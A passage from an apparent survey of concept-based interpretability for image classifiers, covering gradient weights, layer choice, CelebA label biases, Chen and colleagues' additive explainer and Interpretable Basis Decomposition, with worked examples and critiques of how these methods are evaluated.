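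There are good reasons to think that activations often don't move along the gradient of a concept's score when that concept is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a concept's probe vector, which reads the concept from the activations, from its representation vector, the direction the activations move when the concept is present. Accurate reading requires each representation vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' probe vectors, but the probe vectors themselves can overlap heavily. The paper illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "happy" score has gradient (1, 1), the "cat" score has gradient (1, 0), and a cat in the text moves the activations by (1, −1). The "cat" score rises by 1 and the "happy" score doesn't change. But the formula gives "cat" a weight of 1 for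 "happy", because it assumes the activations move along (1, 0).

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this gap in image networks by inserting concepts, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, and recording how the activations moved. The weight vectors of trained classifiers matched the real movement less well than a simpler estimate, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. But *ConceptBasis* (2026) points out that if two concepts tend to occur together, the directions estimated from such averages lean towards each other, even when the concepts' separate effects are perpendicular.

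### Choosing the layer

The formula works at any layer that the target and the concept share, but different layers can give different weights. Even at one layer, the weight depends on the scale of each activation. Multiplying the first feature by 10, and having later layers divide it by 10 before using it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the target's gradient becomes (0.2, 1), the concept's gradient goes from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1), and the weight falls from 1.5 to about 1.01. This happens because the rescaling alters which change in the features counts as the smallest.

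Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the network represents its input, and they leave removing this dependence to future work. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, comparing learned directions in a layer, by replacing the ordinary dot product with one derived from the activations. A similar replacement might help here, but it would also change the weights.

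To choose a layer, Bai and colleagues start with a copy of the target network and retrain only its last layer to detect the concepts. They measure the accuracy on images held out from training, then retrain the last two layers, then the last three, and stop when the accuracy no longer improves. The shared features are the activations that enter the retrained part. In their notation, with $X$ for the input, $X_l$ for the activations of layer $l$ and $C$ for the concepts, the best layer is

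$$l^* = \arg\min_l H(X_l \mid C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X_l; C) = I(X; C).$$

The condition requires the layer to keep all the information the input has about the concepts. Among the layers that meet it, the rule picks the one with the least other information, $H(X_l \mid C)$, which in practice is the last of them.

If the layer is too late, the network may have already discarded some of the information the detector needs. If it is too early, the layer contains several signals that could identify the concept, and the detector may use a different one from the target, so the gradients do not align. Bai and colleagues also found that the detectors' gradients varied more between training runs when retraining started at an earlier layer. In their bird classifiers, the rule generally picked the layer with the best results, and that layer was close to the output in all three network designs.

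The rule assumes that someone is training the detectors. When the concepts are existing outputs, as in the face network, the shared layers are already fixed, and Chen and colleagues report results for only one shared layer. A single layer may also not suit every concept. Pahde and colleagues note that networks learn simple concepts such as colours in early layers and more abstract ones such as "band-aid" closer to the output.

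More recent work confirms that the choice of layer matters. *GCAV* (2025) reports that a related score, based on the target's gradient along a concept direction, varied widely between layers of GoogleNet, an older image network. At one layer, every concept scored high for "zebra".

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) compared two skin-cancer classifiers, one trained on images in which a microscope lens often accompanied melanoma and the other on images without the lens. When shown images with the lens, both classifiers encoded it in their early layers, but only the first still encoded it at the output. The study measured how much of the variation in each layer a concept accounts for, which is different from the gradient weight. Still, the result supports using a late layer, where the network has already dropped much of the information it doesn't use.

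### Which concept explains which

Swapping the target and the concept in the formula gives a weight in the other direction, so if "grey hair" can explain "young", "young" can also explain "grey hair". For the concept with gradient (1, 1), the dot product is still 3, but the squared length of $\nabla t$ is 5, so the reverse weight is 0.6.

The two weights differ only because the gradients have different lengths, which depend on the scale of each score, so the larger weight doesn't show the true direction. Multiplying the weights removes the scale and leaves $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Here the product is 0.9. The angle contains everything the formula captures about the relation itself, apart from the relation's sign, and it is the same whichever concept is used to explain the other. *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias* (Zhang,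 Wang and Zhu, 2017) describes an earlier method that uses the cosine of the angle directly and so doesn't assign a direction. Chen and colleagues set the direction themselves by choosing to explain global attributes through the others.

A measure can also give different values in the two directions without showing which direction is correct. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this in two language models with mathematical concepts, where definitions settle which concept includes which. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. Gangloff built a vector for each concept from its average activations and measured how strongly texts about one concept scored on the other's vector. Texts about the narrower concept should score higher on the broader concept's vector than the other way round. This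 held for only 54–59% of 520 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance, though the scores did reflect how closely related two concepts were. The larger model did contain the missing information, since a linear classifier almost perfectly separated true statements from near misses, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian. Closeness is much easier to measure than direction both for inclusion between definitions and for explanation between scores, although these are different relations.

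### Features shared because of the training data

A large weight may reflect the training photographs more than anything about faces. If two labels nearly always coincide in training, a network can use the same features for both and lose almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in AlexNet, which they trained on CelebA. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the score for "wearing lipstick" because the network was relying on other parts of the face.

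Ordinary accuracy checks don't reveal the problem, because the test photographs have the same coincidences. The error rates for "wearing lipstick" (8.1%) and "double chin" (4.5%) were below the average of 11.1%, yet these were two of the four attributes whose gradients least matched people's judgements of which attributes are related. When Zhang and colleagues tested the network on photographs that broke the five most suspicious patterns, accuracy on the attributes involved dropped from 74% to 40%.

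They also made labels coincide on purpose by picking pairs of attributes, removing some or all of the training images in which the two labels disagreed, and training 70 networks on the results. Removing more images usually distorted the gradients more, but the amount varied widely. A small bias was enough to distort "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose", while "male" and "oval face" were hardly affected. Counting how often two labels occur together is therefore a poor substitute for looking at the gradients.

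In such cases the weight may accurately describe the network. If "lipstick" and "rosy cheeks" depend on some of the same features, an explanation of the network should include that. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the concepts belong together outside the training set, or that one output caused the other. The concepts may also be linked through a third. Zhang and colleagues note that "necktie" is directly related to "male" but only indirectly to "mustache", and a positive weight between "necktie" and "mustache" looks the same whether the relation is direct or indirect.

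### Detectors that share no features with the target

A separately trained eyeglasses detector has its own activations, so its gradient and the face network's gradient are taken with respect to different variables and have no meaningful dot product. If both networks process the same photograph, one can still calculate the weight using their gradients with respect to the shared pixels. This doesn't work if the detector takes a caption as input, because the networks then share neither activations nor pixels.

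Comparing gradients at the pixels works poorly when the concept detectors did not start as copies of the classifier. Bai and colleagues tried this comparison with an Inception v3 bird classifier, measuring what share of a bird's labelled attributes were among the 30 with the highest weights, out of 112. The share was 87% with detectors that started as copies of the classifier, but 54% and 49% with detectors built on two other network designs. Detectors that had the classifier's design but started from a general-purpose image network reached only 58%. They were also less accurate than the copies, at 92% against 97%, which may explain part of the gap. The rest probably arises because they recognise the same attributes from different visual cues, so their gradients at the pixels have little to do with the classifier's.

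## An additive explainer for object parts and face attributes

The gradient formula gives each concept a weight, but the resulting contributions don't add up to the target score. In 2019 Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training a second network, the additive explainer, to produce weights that bring the sum of the contributions close to that score.

### Training a network to supply the weights

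The network under study stays as it is. For each image $I$, the explainer $g_\theta$ returns one weight per concept, $\alpha = g_\theta(I)$. With $\hat{y}$ again for the target score and $y_i$ for the concept scores, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average over many images of

$$L = \Big(\hat{y} - \sum_i \alpha_i y_i - b\Big)^2.$$

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is known as knowledge distillation, so $L$ is the distillation loss.

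The loss compares the explainer with the network, not with the correct answer, so the explainer needs no labels of its own. If the network gives a photograph of a dog a high score for "cat", the explanation has to account for that score, and training on correct labels would make the explainer less accurate about it.

Each target score needs a separate explainer. In the experiments, each explainer is a 152-layer ResNet that takes the activations of the studied network's last convolutional layer as input instead of the image. The ResNet is slightly modified to accept this small input.

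### Why matching the score is not enough

Suppose the target score is 6, two concepts score 2 and 3, and $b$ is zero. All of these weights have a distillation loss of zero:

| Weights | First contribution | Second contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1.5, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (−3, 4) | −6 | 12 | 6 |

The first row attributes the prediction entirely to one concept and the second row entirely to the other. In the last row, the first concept counts against the prediction. Any pair with $2\alpha_1 + 3\alpha_2 = 6$ fits equally well, and with 39 concepts such solutions form a 38-dimensional set.

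The problem arises because the weights can vary by image. If they were fixed, a second image with concept scores 4 and 1 and a target score of 7 would add the equation $4\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 7$, and only (1.5, 1) would satisfy both equations. An explainer that computes new weights for each image can satisfy each equation separately. It must compute all the weights with one set of parameters, but a 152-layer network is flexible enough that this constraint rules out little.

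Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small trained networks for circuits, which are subsets of units that carry out a computation. It found many circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour, and several valid interpretations of each circuit, even under strict causal tests.

When Chen and colleagues trained the explainer with the distillation loss alone, its explanations included very few of the available concepts and left out most of the strongly active ones. They call this biased interpretation and compare it to overfitting, because the task does not fully constrain the explainer. An explanation that names few concepts can be correct, for example if the network recognises birds by the head alone. It is biased if the network uses many concepts, and the distillation loss does not distinguish the two cases.

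### The two prior losses

The extra information comes from the gradient weights $w$, calculated separately for each image. Chen and colleagues add a second loss that penalises the explainer when its weights differ from these:

$$\text{Loss} = L + \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{t}},$$

where $t$ counts the epochs, or passes through the training images, and $\beta$ sets the strength.

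The form of $\mathcal{L}$ depends on whether a concept may count against the target. Detecting a head should never be evidence against an animal, so for object parts all weights have to be positive. The explainer's last step is then $\log(1 + e^x)$, which is positive for every $x$, and any negative gradient weights become zero. The prior loss is the cross-entropy between the two lists after dividing each by its sum:

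$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w) = -\sum_i \bar{w}_i \log \bar{\alpha}_i, \qquad \bar{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \quad \bar{\alpha}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

If $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{\alpha}$ were swapped, the loss would be lowest when a single concept had all the weight, which is the bias the method is meant to prevent.

Face attributes can count for or against a target. For these, the prior loss is the squared distance between the two lists after scaling each to length 1:

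$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha, w) = \left\lVert \frac{\alpha}{\lVert \alpha \rVert} - \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \right\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the gradient weights in the two-concept example are 0.3 and 0.2. The squared distance is 0.34 for the weights (3, 0), 0.89 for (0, 2) and zero for (1.5, 1), so the prior loss favours the last pair. Because both losses rescale the lists, they constrain only the proportions between the weights, and the distillation loss sets the overall size. In this example, only (1.5, 1) has a ratio of 3 to 2 and gives a total of 6.

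The two losses can also conflict. If the sum of the concept scores times their gradient weights is negative, but the target score minus the constant is positive, then no positive multiple of the gradient weights can produce the target score. The explainer must either use weights in different proportions from the gradient weights or miss the target score.

Because the gradient weights are only rough estimates, the prior fades as training goes on. It is meant to steer the explainer away from the worst solutions early on, after which the distillation loss improves the fit. The prior fades slowly, though, because its strength is $\beta$ divided by the square root of the epoch number. With $\beta = 10$, the strength is 10 in the first epoch, 5 in the fourth and still 1 in the hundredth.

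### Object parts in six animals

The first experiment used images of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. For each animal, Chen and colleagues trained four networks designed between 2012 and 2014 to tell it from random images: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. The special training for single-part filters targeted the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters in AlexNet and 512 in the others. Each filter's concept score $y_i$ is its total activation, and the contribution of a part $p$ is the weighted sum of the scores of the filters named after it, $\sum_{i \in p} \alpha_i y_i$.

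For one bird, the explanation attributes 47.4% of the score to the torso, 17.8% to the head, 15.1% to where the head meets the torso, 10.1% to where the body meets the tail, 7.1% to the wing and 2.5% to the legs and feet.

The rebuilt scores classify images almost as accurately as the networks do. The explainer reached 92.6% for AlexNet, compared with 93.9% for the network itself, 93.6% compared with 94.2% for VGG-M, 95.4% compared with 95.5% for VGG-S, and 95.6% compared with 95.4% for VGG-16. Surprisingly, the VGG-16 explainer beat the network it approximates. In their 2018 preprint, Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation may smooth out features that the network uses only for unusual images. They also chose the explainer's cut-off between "yes" and "no" to maximise its accuracy, which may have helped.

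To find out whether the contributions were right, and not just the total, they removed parts from the network. They deleted all activations of the filters for part $p$, recorded the drop in the score $\Delta y_p$, and took the part's true contribution to be

$$y_p^* = y\,\frac{\Delta y_p}{\sum_{p'} \Delta y_{p'}}.$$

For example, if a dog scores 10, removing the eye filters lowers the score by 4, and the drops for all parts add up to 8, then the true contribution of the eyes is 5. True contributions were calculated only for dogs. Each error below is the average gap between the estimated and the true contribution, divided by the average size of the network's score.

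| Part | Distillation loss only | With prior, $\beta = 10$ | With prior, $\beta = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.399 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Mouth and nose | 0.267 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Ear | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Torso | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Leg | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Mean | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The prior reduced the mean error from 0.164 to 0.089, and nearly 90% of the improvement came from the eyes and from the mouth and nose. The error for the eyes is still large at 0.181, since each part would contribute only 0.2 if five parts shared the score equally. The best mean error came with $\beta = 25$, but the other results on parts use $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 10$, the errors for torso and leg were slightly worse than without any prior.

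The explainer's own contribution is less clear. A filter's gradient weight times its activation is already a first estimate of how much the score would drop without that filter. The prior therefore contains a rough version of what the removal test measures, and a stronger prior gave a lower mean error. Chen and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, which is to scale the gradient weights to match the score and use them without the second network, so these results are better evidence for the prior than for the 152-layer explainer.

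The true contributions are also estimates. If a network can recognise a dog from either its eyes or its nose, removing one of them may barely change the score, and the formula then assigns their share to other parts. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, also object that setting activations to zero may not delete a concept completely, or may disturb others. They add that it can produce combinations of activations that no real image would cause, for which the network's output means little. Even so, the removal test is the best evidence in the study because it depends on how the network behaves and not on how the explainer was trained.

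The examples also raise doubt about whether the weights need to vary by image, as Chen and colleagues expected they would between standing and flying birds. The 2018 preprint reports that different images had similar explanations because the networks used similar parts each time. Fixed weights might have done nearly as well here, and if the weights were fixed, two images would have been enough to determine both weights in the two-concept example.

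### Face attributes

The second experiment used the CelebA face network, a VGG-16, with one explainer each for "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young". The prior loss was the squared distance, with $\beta = 3000$.

On average, the explainers were right 87.4% of the time and the network 90.2%. The gap was smallest for "male" and largest for "attractive", where the network was right 81.5% of the time and the explainer 76.8%. Chen and colleagues also gave the explainer random subsets of the attributes, and it matched the network more closely when it had more attributes.

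These figures look less impressive next to an earlier experiment that used no photographs. In *From face images and attributes to attributes*, Torfason, Agustsson and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to predict each CelebA label from the other 39.

| Target | Network | Explainer | Labels only | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.5% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 50.4% |
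| Heavy makeup | 92.3% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 59.5% |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 61.4% |
| Young | 88.3% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| Mean | 90.2% | 87.4% | 85.8% | 61.7% |

With fixed weights and no image, the linear classifier came within 1.6 points of the explainer on average and beat it on "attractive". The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear classifier used people's labels as input and was trained to predict labels correctly, while the explainer used the network's scores and was trained to match the network. But it shows that the attributes predict each other well regardless of how any network uses them, so high accuracy is weak evidence that an explainer has found the network's reasons. The benefit of extra attributes is no stronger evidence, since the accuracy of Torfason and colleagues' label-only predictions, averaged over all the attributes, also rose from 80.8% with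 one known attribute to 87.4% with 39.

### When an absent attribute counts as evidence

Many of the main reasons for "attractive" are absences, such as "not blurry", "not chubby", "no double chin" and "no grey hair". As in the earlier goatee example, a negative concept score times a negative weight raises the target score.

A sum of signed contributions can directly show that the absence of something mattered. Heatmaps have difficulty with such evidence because, according to *What is Missing?* (2026), standard attribution methods highlight only features that are present in the input.

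But the sum makes absent attributes look more informative than they are. In Torfason and colleagues' CelebA test photographs, grey hair is absent from about 97% of faces, and blurriness, chubbiness and a double chin are each absent from about 95%. These absences are also shared by most of the people whom the network does not score as attractive. They rank highly because the explainer measures each contribution from a concept score of zero, where the network is undecided, rather than from the score of a typical face.

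In an invented example, "grey hair" has a weight of −0.2 and scores −5 on the average face, so having no grey hair contributes +1 to that face's score. A face that scores −5.5 on "grey hair" gets +1.1, which looks like a major reason for its score but is only 0.1 more than the average face gets. Subtracting the average contribution from each bar would be more useful, because it would show why this face scored higher than most. The formula still holds if the averages are added to the constant $b$.

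*What is Missing?* reserves the term "encoded absence" for a stricter case, where there is evidence of active inhibition, meaning that a unit's activation falls when the concept appears. In the face network, a negative weight between "grey hair" and "attractive" shows only that some change in the shared features raises one score and lowers the other. That change could come from a grey-hair signal that suppresses "attractive", or from a youth signal that raises "attractive" and lowers "grey hair".

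### The taste behind "attractive"

An explanation of the "attractive" score can at best describe what the network learned from its training labels, and people disagree about this label more than about most. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of the photographs. They disagreed about "attractive" on 377, compared with 181 for "heavy makeup", 169 for "young", 37 for "grey hair" and 23 for "male". Labelling by coin toss would produce about 500 disagreements. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes "attractive" as a subjective attribute, meaning that it depends on the observer's preferences.

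CelebA's own labels are more consistent than that. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face pictures in the dataset, and the labels for "attractive" conflicted in 482 of them, or 9.5%. Two outsiders disagreed almost four times as often. The difference suggests that the labels reflect a fairly stable taste and not just noise, though someone may have labelled the two copies together. A professional labelling company made the labels, and CelebA's creators did not publish the instructions it worked from.

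*Beyond Identity* (2020) reports that a face labelled attractive in CelebA is usually that of a young woman, most likely with makeup and accessories. The explainer may therefore be describing the network quite well when it lists "young" and "no grey hair" as reasons for "attractive", but the network has learned one company's judgement of which celebrities are attractive.

Errors in the other labels affect the concepts too. Wu and colleagues checked 500 photographs labelled "goatee" in CelebA and judged 57.4% of the labels wrong, partly because short facial hair is ambiguous. For "grey hair", they judged 17% wrong. A detector trained on such labels can match them with high accuracy and still respond to something other than what its name suggests, so a contribution from "no goatee" needs more caution than one from "no grey hair".

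### A reference built from the prior

Removing filters gave the part experiment an outside check. The same test doesn't work for the face attributes, because they are parallel outputs: deleting the "grey hair" output leaves the "attractive" score exactly as it was. Chen and colleagues instead approximate the true contributions as

$$c^* = y \circ w\,\frac{\lVert \alpha \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

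where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. These are the contributions that the gradient weights would give after scaling them to the length of the explainer's own weights. The explainer's contributions are $c = y \circ \alpha$, so the error is

$$c^* - c = \lVert \alpha \rVert \; y \circ \left( \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert \alpha \rVert} \right).$$

During training, the prior loss penalises the squared length of the expression in brackets, with its sign reversed. An explainer that copied the proportions of the gradient weights would have an error of zero, even if those weights were wrong.

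This limits what the reported results can show. Chen and colleagues measure the error by its entropy, which is higher when the errors spread more widely. It was 0.48 on average with the prior and 1.65 without it, while the entropy of the supposedly true contributions was 1.16. Without the prior, the errors therefore varied more than the quantities being estimated. These results confirm that the two kinds of explainer give very different weights and that the prior pulled one of them towards $w$, but they do not show which is closer to what the network does. The filter-by-filter entropies in the part experiment have the same weakness because they use the same reference.

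Chen and colleagues give a reason to distrust the reference for the face attributes. For single images, it relies on much the same assumption as an earlier method they discuss in the appendix to the preprint, which takes a feature's importance to be proportional to its gradient. They call this assumption quite problematic, and acceptable in the earlier method only because that method explains groups of images, so errors on single images matter less.

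The prior's influence probably also lasted longer than the phrase "early epochs" suggests. With $\beta = 3000$, its strength after 100 epochs is still 300. By the published formulas, weights pointing 10 degrees away from the gradient weights add as much to the loss at that strength as missing the target score by 3 points. The "attractive" scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.27, based on the entropy that Chen and colleagues report and assuming natural logarithms. The preprint used a $\beta$ of 0.2 for the same task.

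A strong prior should make the scores harder to match, and on faces it did. The entropies of the target score and of the residual can be converted into the share of the score's variance that the explainer fails to reproduce, again assuming natural logarithms and the bell-shaped distributions that Chen and colleagues use:

| Target | Unexplained without the prior | Unexplained with the prior |
|---|---|---|
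| Attractive | 29% | 41% |
| Heavy makeup | 7% | 22% |
| Male | 3% | 4% |
| Young | 28% | 27% |

The prior worsened the fit considerably for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" and negligibly for the other two attributes. Some loss of fit is acceptable if it makes the contributions more accurate, but for faces the evidence that it does is the circular comparison. On object parts, the prior improved the fit for all four network designs, leaving less than 2% of the variance unexplained. The filters lie on the path to the animal score, so they carry most of the information it depends on, whereas "attractive" can depend on shared features that none of the other 39 attributes use.

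Later work has not found a generally accepted ground truth for how much each concept contributes to a prediction. *CE-FAM* (2025), which explains image classifiers through named concepts and the regions where they appear, states that none is available and evaluates the contributions it computes by inspecting examples. In one, ResNet50 had mistaken an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and masking the yellow regions of the image corrected the answer. Changing the input this way gives at least some evidence about a single concept from outside the explanation method.

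### An opaque network behind the sum

The explainer is itself a deep network, with more than nine times as many layers as the VGG-16 it explains. A reader can see that "grey hair" received a weight of −0.2 on one face and −0.1 on another, but not why it received those weights.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) had already considered this problem in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They build classifiers of the same form, whose prediction is a sum of concept scores multiplied by weights that depend on the input. They argue that such a model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network if nothing constrains the weights.

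Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is only one concept and it scores 1 on every image. The explainer can match the network perfectly by calculating the target score and returning it as the weight. The explanation would then credit the whole score to a concept that carries no information. The same could happen with 39 detectors for meaningless patterns, because the explainer reads activations from which it can, in principle, calculate both the patterns' scores and the target.

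Something similar happens in practice with other learned explainers. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that trains one model to select the important pixels of an image and another to classify the image from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, the method reached 96% accuracy with a single pixel. One pixel cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so the first model must have been recognising the digit and passing on the answer through its choice of pixel. Chen and colleagues' explainer has no second model, but it could still pass on its own answer because its weights affect the total directly.

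This is why a close match to the target score is weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of faithfulness by replacing an explanation's concepts with random ones, which should make the match worse. One earlier measure, which trains about a million parameters to map the concepts back to the network's activations, failed this test. In one version, its output matched the network's top answer 97.6% of the time with random concepts and 9% of the time with perfect ones. They conclude that the step from explanation to output should be simple and have no trained parameters. They did not test the additive explainer, but its weights come from a far larger trained network, and it would be easy to run the same check on it using meaningless detectors.

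Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer is a black box, but argue that the explanation is still highly transparent because it is a sum. Anyone can check that the contributions add up to the rebuilt score, and compare that score with the network's to see how much is missing. But the sum doesn't show how the explainer arrived at the weights, and the contributions can be wrong even if they add up to the rebuilt score.

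Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose a more substantial answer, which is to require that inputs with similar concept scores get similar weights. In training, they penalise the difference between the gradient of the prediction and the gradient it would have if the weights were constant:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert,$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the list of weights and $J_h(x)$ contains the gradients of the concept scores. When this is small, a weight really does tell how the prediction changes with its concept near that input. In the extreme case above, the concept's gradient is zero but the prediction's is not, so the penalty would catch it. Their models have the sum built in from the start, so the penalty shapes the classifier itself. For a network that already exists, one could use the network's own gradient in place of $\nabla_x f(x)$ and train the explainer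 to match it. That would use the same information as the gradient prior, but it would fit all the concepts' weights together instead of one at a time.

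## Decomposing a class score into named concepts

At a classifier's last layer, calculating all the weights together from the network's own coefficients is simpler than training an additive explainer. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2018 with the 660 detectors they had trained on Broden, and named the method Interpretable Basis Decomposition.

### Splitting the class's weights

In a network such as ResNet, the last layer computes a class's target score from the activations $a$ as $\hat{y} = w^\top a + b$. The class's weight vector $w$ has one coefficient per activation and is the same for every image. Each concept detector has a weight vector over the same activations, which Zhou and colleagues centre and scale to length 1 to get a concept direction $q_i$. They then write the class's vector as a sum of concept directions:

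$$w = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r.$$

The coefficients $s_i$ are the ones that make the leftover vector $r$ as short as possible, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. Multiplying everything by an image's activations gives

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(q_i^\top a) + r^\top a + b.$$

This is the additive form, where $s_i$ is the weight, $q_i^\top a$ is the concept's score and $r^\top a$ is the residual. The equation is exact for every image because $r$ is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for.

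To keep the list short, the method adds concepts greedily. At each step it tries every remaining concept, recalculates all the coefficients, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest $r$. All the coefficients must be positive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "living room" has the weight vector (3, 2), "table" has the direction (1, 0) and "sofa" has (0.6, 0.8). On its own, "table" would get a coefficient of 3 and leave a vector of length 2. "Sofa" would get 3.4 and leave a vector of length 1.2, so the method picks "sofa" first. Adding "table" then gives

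$$1.5 \times (1, 0) + 2.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 2),$$

and nothing is left over. The coefficient of "sofa" has dropped from 3.4 to 2.5, and "table" gets 1.5 instead of the 3 it would have had alone.

For an image with activations (2, 1) and $b = 0$, the score is 8, of which "table" contributes 3 and "sofa" contributes 5. Calculating the weights jointly avoids the double counting that comes from calculating them one at a time, but it also makes each contribution depend on which other concepts are on the list. If nobody had labelled sofas, "table" would contribute 6 of the 8 for the same network and image.

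### Why only positive coefficients

Zhou and colleagues exclude negative coefficients because they consider the negation of a concept harder to understand than the concept itself. A concept can still lower the class score when its own score is negative, since its coefficient is positive. But if the network lowers its score for "bedroom" whenever it detects sky, the decomposition can't give "sky" a negative coefficient, and the effect ends up in the residual.

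This may be a large loss. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines a bird classifier that computes its class scores from named concepts, so each concept's contribution to a score is exact. For a bird with a red patch on a white breast, several of the largest contributions come from absent concepts, even though contributions are measured relative to the average training image.

### One heatmap per concept

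The activations $a$ are averages over the cells of a coarse grid on the image, so the concept's contribution is the average of $s_i\,(q_i^\top A_{uv})$ over the cells, where $A_{uv}$ is the activation vector in one cell. Colouring each cell by its term in this average shows where the contribution comes from. The maps for all the concepts and the residual add up to the network's usual heatmap for the class.

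In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a network labels a photograph "topiary garden":

| Component | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% |
| Tail | 6.60% |
| Brush | 5.72% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% |
| Sheep | 4.53% |
| Flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

"Tail" and "sheep" make some sense for bushes clipped into animal shapes. But they do not show that the network detected a sheep, because $q_i^\top a$ omits the detector's constant term, so it can be positive even when the detector's probability is well below 50%.

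The lists are more informative when they look wrong. VGG16 correctly labelled one photograph "crosswalk" and another "market", but "airplane" was among the main contributions to the first label and "sofa" to the second. Both networks misclassified a photograph of a recreation room in which playing cards covered a table. ResNet18 labelled it "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", while VGG16 labelled it "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". A single heatmap over the table could not have distinguished these two mistakes.

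VGG16 and AlexNet have several layers after the last convolutional one, so they have no fixed weight vector to split. Zhou and colleagues instead use the gradient of the class score, averaged over the grid. The list of concepts then changes with the image, and the sum is only approximate.

### What the residual measures

"Topiary garden" is a favourable example. For ResNet50 trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the 660 concepts. They do not define the percentage. If it is a share of the score, as in the table, the named concepts account for about a third of the score. If it is the length of $r$ relative to the length of $w$, the named concepts account for 57% of the squared length of $w$, because $r$ is perpendicular to every concept in the list.

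They also warn that the residual might not approach zero even with a very large dictionary, because a network may rely on visual features for which people have no concept. It seems at least as serious a problem that the residual could be small even if the directions didn't represent meaningful concepts. ResNet18's last layer has 512 activations, so even 660 random directions would almost certainly be enough to rebuild any class's weights exactly if the method could use all of them with positive or negative coefficients. A small residual is therefore informative only if the list of concepts is short, and ideally only when compared with the residual from an equally short list of random directions.

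Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, made a similar comparison using heatmaps instead of the residual. They split the explanation of a ResNet18 scene classifier into four heatmaps, covered the image patches each ranked highest, and tracked how fast the class score fell. Lower results are better. The concept directions from 2018 scored 2.57, against 3.23 for random subspaces, so the named directions capture something the network relies on. Unnamed subspaces fitted to the network's own responses did better still at 2.16, but the test covered only seven classes and the error margins were as large as 0.40.

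### Named attributes first, unnamed features second

A residual of 65.9% is also hard to study, because $r$ is a different vector for every class. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, tried to compress the unexplained part into a few features that all classes share. They begin with a sparse linear model $W_A$, like the one in their comparison of ADE20k and Pascal. It predicts the class $k$ that the network chose from $A(x)$, the list of ones and zeros for the attributes that people have marked in photograph $x$:

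$$\min_{W_A} \sum_x \text{CE}\big(k,\; W_A^\top A(x)\big) + \lambda \lVert W_A \rVert_1,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the last term pushes most coefficients to zero. A second step keeps $W_A$ fixed and adds a correction computed from the network's activations $f(x)$:

$$\min_{U, V} \sum_x \text{CE}\big(k,\; W_A^\top A(x) + V^\top U f(x)\big).$$

The matrix $U$ reduces the activations to a few unnamed features, and $V$ gives each feature a weight for each class. The attributes are fitted first because, if both parts were trained together, the unnamed features could copy the network's last layer and leave nothing for the attributes to explain.

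Attributes can have negative weights here, but the explanation is no longer directly tied to the network's coefficients, because $W_A$ shows only which human labels predict the network's decisions.

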